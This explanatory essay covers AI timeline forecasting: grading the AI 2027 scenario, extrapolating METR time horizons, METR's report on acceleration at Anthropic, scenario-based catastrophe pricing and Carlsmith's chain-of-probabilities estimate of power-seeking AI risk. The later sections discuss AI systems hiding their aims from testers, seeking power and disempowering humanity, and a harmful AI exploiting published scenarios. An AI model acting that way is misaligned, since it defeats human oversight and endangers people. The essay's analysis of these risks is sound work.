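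*AI 2027* describes a scenario that its authors thought was plausible but faster than they expected. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* gives the years by which three of them thought there was an even chance of strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. Those years were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when the scenario was published, and had moved to 2030, 2033 and 2035 by November 2025. In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, one author put the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for aggressiveness, which implies about a 20% chance that events would move at least that fast.

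The most likely year for an event can come well before the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and less than 10% in any later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

Anyone grading a scenario needs to know which of these its writer meant. A writer who gave the pace of *AI 2027* a 20% chance should expect slower progress, so progress at that pace would suggest that the writer had been too cautious.

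### Two gradings

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) gave each of the scenario's numerical predictions a pace, where 1 means that reality is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast as predicted. The overall pace was about 0.65. The project graded the scenario again in August, and the table gives results from both rounds.

| Prediction | In the scenario | Outcome |
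|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's lag behind the best US models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months, on one combined score |
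| China's government merges its AI projects | Begins in mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |

The overall pace gives new dates for the rest of the scenario. *AI 2027* goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would come 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months to 33 ÷ 0.65 = 51 months after publication, or from around the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The authors then used a separate model to account for slower growth in computing power and staff, and got a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

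The 65% depends on how the results were combined. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, most of which was growing on schedule. Averaging within each category before combining the categories, so that no one subject dominated, gave 58% to 66%. Treating all fifteen predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging by category is reasonable, because the uncertainty was mostly about how capable a given amount of computing power would make AI, and growth in computing power doesn't resolve that. But the choice matters a great deal, because the same data would put automated coding in April 2028 at a pace of 58% and in May 2027 at a pace of 84%.

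The forecast of how quickly AI would become able to complete longer coding tasks can be scored in two ways, because the line on the published graph contained an error. Progress was on schedule compared with a central run of the original model, at 1.04 times the predicted pace, but it was only 0.66 times the pace shown by the published line. A strict judge would use the published line, since that was the prediction people saw.

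The hardest quantity to grade was uplift, meaning how much faster AI research goes because AI is helping. It scored only about 17%, mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. In an invented example, they first put uplift at 1.3 and predict that it will reach 1.5 within a year. They later decide that it really started at 1.1 and has now reached 1.3. Uplift has risen by the predicted 0.2, but only to the level they first assumed for the start, so a grade based on the level is zero. The low score therefore doesn't show that AI's contribution was growing at 17% of the expected rate.

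In the later grading, on 16 August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the overall pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75%, AI would automate coding in mid-2027.

Progress may have sped up between the two gradings, but the list of predictions also changed. The second grading left out the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and the computing figures for late 2025 because they were old. It also split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal AI systems, and omitted the computing budget of China's leading company because there was too little data. Changes like these can move an average on their own. If five measures score 20%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 95%, their mean is 65%, but without the lowest it is about 76%. The removed benchmarks included SWE-bench, where AI had gained only 2.5 of the predicted 13 percentage points. Dropping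 old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but a forecaster's long-term record should keep them.

The scenario's clearest qualitative miss was about China. In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the government merges the country's AI projects and makes buying chips a high priority. The authors concede that they would probably have heard by August if this had happened, though they still thought their estimate that China had 12% of the world's AI computing power was reasonable. A slower pace of AI progress doesn't explain this miss well, because the merger was a political decision that the leadership might make next year or never.

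The authors called their forecast of public salience, or how prominent AI is in people's minds, their biggest predictive error. Their chosen survey showed no increase, although they thought AI was much more prominent than a year earlier, and they wondered whether another measure would have been better. They may be right about the survey, but a forecaster who replaces a measure after seeing an unfavorable result can make almost any prediction look correct. It is safer to record the miss and add the new measure for the next round.

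### Who does the grading

The people who wrote the scenario made all these judgments themselves. They know what they meant, and they reported several results that made them look bad. They also published a spreadsheet of the predictions and outcomes, so others can redo the averages. But they chose which sentences counted as predictions, and some were easy. For example, they admit that the passage on how companies train AI to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

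According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the project also offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Bets are another useful check because both sides have to agree in advance on what would settle them.

A prediction is harder to reinterpret later if its grader has already written down what evidence would reverse the verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outsider's assessment of a 2024 essay that had predicted AGI by 2027, did this for each of its verdicts. It rated three of the major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

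In August *AI 2027* clarified that its authors' own forecasts of AI milestones now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. This separates questions about technology from questions about politics, but it also gives the forecasters a possible excuse. If AI is late and governments have imposed even mild restrictions, someone has to decide how much of the delay those restrictions caused. The forecasters could reduce this problem by listing in advance which laws or agreements would count.

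### Whether early successes support the later chapters

The early chapters mostly continue trends that were visible in 2025. In the later chapters, AI removes one constraint on research after another, until people can no longer follow the work. A forecaster could predict the trends correctly and still be wrong about what happens to the constraints.

People who reject the later chapters of *AI 2027* made much the same predictions as its supporters for the period covered by the early ones. In July 2025, an author of *AI 2027* and an author of *AI as Normal Technology*, who expects change to take decades, attended a two-day workshop. According to Asterisk, the participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Both groups expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but thought it might still fail to book a flight in 2029.

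The rule for updating odds shows that the success of such predictions is only weak evidence for the fast view. Suppose you give the fast view a 20% chance, or odds of one to four. If the early predictions had a 90% chance of coming true on the fast view and 75% on the slow one, their success multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2. That raises the probability from 20% to 23%. If an event with a 50% chance on the fast view and 5% on the slow one happened instead, the probability would rise from 20% to 71%.

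The scenario contains some of the more informative events. By March 2027 AI has automated coding, and OpenBrain's progress on algorithms is four times as fast as it would be without AI. Experiments and the choice of what to study still limit the speedup. It would count against the later chapters if AI did nearly all the coding at a real company and research barely sped up, and in their favour if AI quickly got better at choosing good experiments. In January 2027 the scenario's AI is as good at choosing them as a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

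The AI Futures Project is less confident about the later chapters of its scenario. It starts its role-playing exercises in April 2027 of the story because it considers that the last point that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, governments may consider extreme measures. Most of the more than thirty runs have ended in superintelligence, with the AI following human intentions in some and not in others. A few have led to a world war.

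In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus objects that *AI 2027* lacks a serious analysis of alternatives and that each passage is less likely than the one before. The second point is true of any sequence of events, and it is a good reason not to treat the ending as a prediction. *AI 2027* does have a second, more hopeful ending, but both endings start from roughly the same premises, so neither covers the case where AI doesn't soon automate research.

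When Collier asked Kokotajlo how far his record since 2021 should increase her trust in *AI 2027*, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* covers fewer years than his 2021 scenario, which should make it easier to get right, but it includes more changes in how AI works. A single good scenario is also weak evidence, particularly when its author is better known because it turned out well.

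### Pricing disasters that have never happened

*AI 2027* follows one path in detail. People who prepare for disasters need many scenarios, with estimates of how often each kind of disaster might happen and how much damage it would do. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that some people invent catastrophes and others make these estimates.

American insurers already do part of this. Under the federal terrorism insurance programme, the government sends them a description of a hypothetical attack and asks them to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. It doesn't ask how likely the attack is. In one example, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, and the wind carries radioactive material about ten kilometres to the northeast. The exact location lets insurers look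 up which buildings and employers they cover there.

Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into three classes:

- Observed events have happened, so analysts can study how often they occur and what they cost.
- Imagined events have not happened, but someone has described them in enough detail for others to price them. The Atlanta bombing is one.
- Unimagined events are possible, but nobody has thought of them yet.

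Writing a new scenario moves an event from the unimagined class to the imagined one. If the event later happens, it becomes observed.

To put a price on a class of event, Carpenter and colleagues start from a compound Poisson model, which insurers use for rare, expensive events. It treats both the number of disasters and the cost of each as random:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Here N is the number of disasters in a period and each Z is the cost of one disaster. In the simple version, disasters arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ per year. If their average cost is ξ, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. Suppose underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, think an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would happen once in fifty years and cost $30 billion. The expected loss is 0.02 × $30 billion, or $600 million a year. Most years would have no losses, but there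 would be an 18% chance of at least one attack in a decade.

An agency would write one scenario, send it to the underwriters, collect their estimates of its rate and cost, and add the result to a running total. It would then publish the scenario with the revised estimates and start on another. Suppose disasters of known kinds cost $200 million a year on average and the grid attack adds $600 million, for a total of $800 million. An analyst who didn't use invented scenarios might still learn of a quarter of the added risk by chance, and would estimate $350 million.

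Carpenter and colleagues call this $450 million gap the analyst's bias, but they measure it against the agency's estimate rather than the true risk. If the grid attack's true expected cost were only $100 million a year, the right total would be $300 million, and the analyst who ignored the scenario would be much closer than the agency. The method therefore improves the estimate only if the underwriters price imagined events reasonably well.

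The main reason to keep underwriters separate from the writers is that a writer's job is to invent a coherent disaster, and someone who has spent weeks on one may come to believe in it. Underwriters who had no part in the story can judge that it would almost never happen. Carpenter and colleagues show that this separation can correct an exaggerated scenario if underwriters become more sceptical as the claimed disaster grows, but they assume this behaviour and do not test it. Vivid details could sway underwriters too, as they swayed the professional forecasters in Istanbul.

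The insurance precedent supports the method's estimates of cost better than its estimates of probability. An insurer knows what its buildings in Atlanta are worth, but has no comparable record for estimating how often someone will use AI to attack a grid. The chance of a bombing at that exact corner and minute is practically zero, so underwriters also have to choose a wider group of similar attacks and set a rate for that. If two scenarios belong to the same group, adding both would count some of the risk twice.

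Real disasters may not occur independently. Once attackers discover a new technique, several attacks may follow quickly, and a failed power grid can bring down transport and financial markets. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this and think a more complicated model could include these links. They also raise a problem specific to AI. A system that wanted to cause harm might read the published scenarios and choose something people hadn't prepared for, so they suggest keeping some scenarios secret.

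These estimates take a long time to check. The chance of a decade passing without the grid attack is 82% if the true rate is once in fifty years, and 37% if it is once in ten. Ten quiet years would therefore only slightly favour the lower estimate, whereas a year was enough to show that the SWE-bench forecast in *AI 2027* was wrong.

The method also cannot quantify events that nobody imagines. The total leaves them out however many scenarios the agency publishes, and the model cannot estimate how many remain. Using writers from different backgrounds should uncover more of them, but writers tend to think of disasters that resemble ones they already know. If they stop producing new ideas, they may have covered most of the dangers, or they may be unable to imagine the rest. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have worked through a long list may become overconfident and underestimate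 what is missing from it.

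## Extrapolating trends to a date

Nobody has a record of disasters that have never happened, but researchers do have years of measurements of what AI can do. A forecaster can take the current level of some measure, choose the level that would count as a milestone, and calculate when the trend will reach it. If the measure keeps doubling at a steady rate, the calculation is

time to milestone = doubling time × log₂(required level ÷ current level)

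The date moves whenever someone revises one of these three inputs. It can move even further if growth isn't a steady doubling.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 there was no good measure of how close AI had come to human ability, so Ajeya Cotra used computing power instead. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, she asked when someone could afford to train AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To estimate how much computation the training would need, she compared it with natural processes. The smallest was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations, and the largest was the computation animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which depended on how much training a neural network comparable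 to a brain would require.

Cotra then projected cheaper chips, more efficient algorithms and larger budgets, and worked out when each amount of computation would become affordable. Her median date was around 2050.

If the price of computation and the amount that algorithms need both halve every two and a half years, close to what Cotra assumed, each extra factor of ten in the requirement adds about four years once budgets stop growing. The largest comparison requires 10¹⁷ times as much computation as the smallest, so the choice of comparison matters far more than the exact trend in chip prices. Developers had passed 10²⁴ operations by 2023 without transforming the world, which counts against the smallest comparison but not the others. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate research would be enough.

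### How METR measures progress

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced a more direct measure in 2025. Most tests of AI soon become too easy, and scores on a new test aren't comparable with scores on the old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR avoided this problem by rating every task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR combined three sets of tasks, from small pieces of programming that take a few seconds to research problems that can take experts eight hours.

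AI succeeds less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon means that the AI completes about half of the tasks that would take a person two hours, not that the AI works for two hours.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. On the kind of curve METR uses, those two figures imply that the odds of success fall by a third each time task length doubles. If the curve held for very short tasks, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds or less. The 50% figure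 was uncertain, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours, because METR had few long tasks to test.

METR first estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and found that horizons had doubled about every four months since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, puts recent growth higher still, at about tenfold a year. Going from a four-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 5.4 doublings, which is 38 months at the seven-month rate and 22 months at the four-month rate.

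The forum post also gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, for which companies had previously used little computing power. A company can raise reinforcement learning's share of its computing budget from 1% to 50% only once, and after that the amount it uses can grow only as fast as the budget. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and linked it to models that reason step by step before answering. The paper compared several curves, from a straight line to one that shoots up towards infinity, by how well each predicted data not used to fit it.

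*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version of METR's time horizon measure, published in November 2026. The new tasks include much longer ones and some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that AI did worse on judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Another problem is that METR has to estimate how long a person would need for the longest tasks instead of timing someone.

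### A simple model from August 2026

The AI Futures Project initially used time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. But nobody knew what time horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) therefore added two other measures to the AI Futures Model: the leading company's revenue and how much AI speeds up its programmers.

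They think the speedup is the best of the three. In a simple version of the calculation, they subtract one from the speedup to get AI's contribution, since a speedup of 1x means that AI gives no help, and assume that this contribution doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that AI already made coding twice as fast, that its contribution doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of 20x. The contribution then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

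| Change | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Contribution doubles every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Starting speedup is 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Required speedup is 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

All three alternatives have some support. The 3.5 months comes from surveys asking Anthropic's staff how much AI was helping them. Their average answer rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so AI's contribution (the part above 1x) grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey followed the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good for its date. The 1.2x is the top of the range that METR found in an experiment with programmers, though METR thought its result was too low because people who expected a lot from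 AI were less willing to take part. The 32x is the median from the full model.

The surveys probably exaggerate. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, points out that a literal 4x would make AI as valuable to Anthropic as having all its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, which Redwood Research thinks is very unlikely. But if the staff always reported three times AI's real contribution, the true speedup would have gone from 1.08x to 2x, and AI's contribution would still have grown twelvefold. The surveys would then give the right doubling time but too high a starting point. They would give too short a doubling time only if the exaggeration had grown.

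The full model also includes growth in computing power and staff, and the effect of AI on the speed of AI research. Kokotajlo was struck that all three measures gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that suited their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before choosing his own inputs. Halstead thought the model's forecasts were overconfident, so he cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

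### When each doubling is faster than the last

Steady doubling is also an assumption, and dropping it can move a date by more than any of the changes in the table. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 3.6 months and the third 3.24. An infinite number of these doublings would take 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months in total, so AI would reach any level the forecaster requires within 40 months.

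The next table starts from a time horizon of four hours and gives the months needed to reach three longer ones.

| Required horizon | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each takes 10% less | Each takes 20% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 5.4 | 22 | 17 | 14 |
| One working year | 9.0 | 36 | 24 | 17 |
| A thousand working years | 18.9 | 76 | 35 | 20 |

If the doubling time stays constant, the forecast date depends heavily on whether an Automated Coder requires a horizon of a month or a thousand years. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, the required horizon hardly matters. It is hard to tell from past data which assumption is right, because the first few doublings are so similar in length that ordinary noise hides the difference. The coding speedup forecast is less sensitive to this assumption because its target is only 4.25 doublings away. Making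 each doubling 10% shorter than the last reduces the forecast from 21 months to 18, which is one reason Lifland and colleagues prefer the coding speedup measure.

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*, centred on its choice of curve. Some of the model's runs used a constant doubling time, but in others each doubling took 10% less time than the last. titotal objected that *AI 2027* gave little justification for the accelerating curve, which fitted the historical data badly when extended backwards. Other curves fitted as well or better and led to very different dates.

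titotal also showed that the accelerating runs barely depended on how good AI was at the start. The figures above show why. If today's horizon were four seconds instead of four hours, steady four-month doublings would take 47 months longer to reach a working year. With each doubling 10% shorter, the delay would be only 11 months, although the AI would be starting from a level 3,600 times lower. A model that responds so little to present evidence gets most of its answer from the assumed shape of the curve.

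Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted several of the criticisms and corrected errors, but defended the idea of accelerating growth. He argued that people can work on projects of almost any length by planning, checking and recovering from mistakes, so an AI that could do everything people can would have no upper limit on its time horizon. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate always remains finite. This is a good argument that growth in time horizons must speed up at some point if AI is to match people, but it doesn't show that the speedup has begun or that 10% is the right figure. The model's forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland had set his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he didn't know about.

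### METR's report on Anthropic

A few months after the August forecast, METR published the first detailed outside estimate of how fast AI was improving inside a leading company, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with access to test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, staff surveys and about fifteen interviews.

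METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. That score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

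The estimate depends on how METR analysed the scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

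METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up further in the next twelve months, such as shortages of data or of computing power for experiments. It found no significant ones. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that it was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

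Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to state its main conclusions and say which depended on the missing evidence. It said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

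That is a reasonable defence of secrecy, but it leaves forecasters relying on METR's judgment. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate badly needed more and better concrete evidence. Some critics also question how independent METR can be when it needs Anthropic's cooperation to gain access.

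### How the forecasts changed

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project published new dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They first worked out how much of the acceleration was due to AI. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the change on a multiplicative scale, AI alone makes progress 2^0.8 (about 1.7) times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end.

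The 1.7-fold speedup applies to AI progress as a whole, so it matters much more than making programmers 1.7 times as productive. Faster programmers still have to wait for experiments to finish. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this speedup put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, whereas in August they had judged it to be behind.

Even the most aggressive version of the August model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. When something so unlikely seems to have happened, a forecaster should doubt both the observation and the model. Suppose a forecaster had 80% confidence in the August model and 20% in another model that gave the same result a 40% chance. If METR's estimate is right, Bayes' rule implies that their confidence in the August model should fall to 29%.

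Lifland and colleagues now focused on a later milestone than the Automated Coder. A superhuman AI researcher, as they define it, exists once a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November all the authors thought it would probably happen during 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that by the end of that year AI would be better than top experts at virtually every task. They used several methods:

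| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match the 1.7x speedup | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speedup for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
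| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending the speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates span about sixteen months. Most of the methods use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate, so most of the dates would be too early if Anthropic's recent progress was a temporary jump. Davidson's model also applies only if the returns to research effort are high enough for AI software to keep accelerating its own improvement.

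Lifland and colleagues got the earliest date by running the August model many times with different inputs, discarding the runs that didn't show a 1.7-fold speedup in November, and taking the median of the rest. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 400 runs in 10,000 would meet that condition. In those that do, AI is usually already as good as a median human researcher at choosing experiments in September 2026. If the real speedup had another cause, these runs would match the present for the wrong reason and could be badly wrong about 2027. Lifland and colleagues got later dates when they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May. They couldn't reach a firm conclusion about where the August model had gone wrong.

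All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. That assumption is less safe than it was, since Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow its work, and Lifland and colleagues themselves want an industry-wide pause. Allowing for a possible slowdown makes a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 less likely overall.

Others who took METR's report seriously changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought some people were treating a real possibility as the expected outcome, and that small differences in acceleration can greatly change the date.

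### Whether AI caused the acceleration

The new dates depend on AI having caused most of the change that METR measured. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests a different cause. The scores of the best models in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI started using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when they did so by about the same factor. Each company therefore doubled its rate of progress once, at different times, and the industry as a whole did not speed up twice. Anthropic's acceleration could have come from the same improvement in training, a year later.

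This would explain why METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when it includes every developer. If AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration, it would be speeding up progress 1.3 times under the lower estimate, compared with 1.7 times under the higher one. METR says it may have overstated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, and it thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. But it also gives reasons it may have understated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

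The two explanations imply different trends in 2027. A better training method would increase the rate of progress once, and scores would then rise along a steeper line. If AI is speeding up its own development, the line should keep getting steeper. About a year of noisy scores is too little to tell a steeper line from a curve. Anthropic removed the part of the report with the evidence that would help most.

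### Benchmarks and real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam made a different objection, that the tests behind these forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. OpenAI and Google had published figures on how often AI completed real tasks inside their companies. Naam calculated that AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after adjusting in AI's favour for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the capabilities index and METR's tests were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one. The original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too long.

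A constant gap would delay the forecasts without invalidating the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, based on OpenAI's 80% horizon rising much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's own account sounds more impressive. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the success rate of the company's AI agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

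Both descriptions can be right. If we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit the kind of curve METR uses to those four percentages, the 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes. That is a doubling every five months, only a little slower than on METR's tests. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. The curve became flatter, so AI improved a lot on long tasks it usually failed and very little on short tasks it should have been able to do reliably. The 80% figures are rough, since all four percentages are below 50%, but the 17-minute figure is close to Naam's sixteen minutes.

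Part of Naam's gap arises because METR's task times are for a generally skilled programmer. Naam notes that a specialist who knows the work can be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied, only about a threefold gap would remain at OpenAI. Before Naam's article, Redwood Research had estimated in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that horizons on randomly chosen tasks at AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, and it saw no sign that this gap was growing quickly. On programming tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, Redwood thought horizons were about 20 times longer than on METR's tests.

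People can use an unreliable AI more easily when they can check its work quickly. If each attempt has a 46% chance of success and attempts are independent, four attempts have a 91% chance of including at least one success, and a quick test can find it. Without such a test, someone has to read all four. The success rates of OpenAI's agents also vary widely between jobs, with 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

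Naam's data are compatible with METR's finding that AI has sped up research, because a researcher who checks the results can benefit from an assistant that often fails. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the speedup came from AI helping researchers rather than working alone. The data are stronger evidence against a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. To replace its human researchers, a company would need AI that notices its own mistakes over weeks of work, but the 80% horizon at OpenAI was still well under an hour.

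## Estimating risk as a chain of probabilities

Knowing when a superhuman AI researcher might arrive leaves open how dangerous it would be. Forecasters can't extrapolate that danger from a trend, because AI has never taken control of a country, let alone the world. Many of them instead list the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. For three steps, the rule is

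P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

Every probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The chain rule is always true, but people disagree about which steps to list and what probabilities to assign them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of this kind for AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy and first released in April 2021. He estimated the chance that AI systems will take power from people by 2070 and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

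The systems he has in mind outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. He calls such a system misaligned if, in the situations it actually meets, it would seek power in ways people did not intend.

| By 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
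|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% | 5.4% |
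| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. He left a 20% chance that the second premise is false because collections of specialised tools might do most jobs without any one system that plans and understands power. On the third, he expected testing to reveal many problems before anyone used a system, and he thought a system would hide its aims only under fairly specific conditions. But companies might misjudge a very profitable system, or knowingly take the risk because their rivals were taking it.

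The fourth premise assumes that people fail to learn enough from smaller accidents. He thought this more likely than not, since some developers are less careful than others and countries cooperate poorly. A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still very far from losing control of the world. Governments might also respond to a first disaster with bans, much as some countries cut back nuclear power after accidents, so he gave the fifth premise a probability of only 40%. He admitted he hadn't thought much about the sixth.

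The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the individual steps.

The total also rises as the early premises come true. Lifland and colleagues, who expect a superhuman AI researcher within a few years, would presumably put the first premise close to 100%. Setting it to 100% raises the product from 5.1% to 7.9%, and setting the second to 100% as well raises it to 9.9%. These calculations leave the last four probabilities unchanged, although the early arrival of such AI could affect them too, for example by leaving less time to make AI safe.

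### Ten points either way

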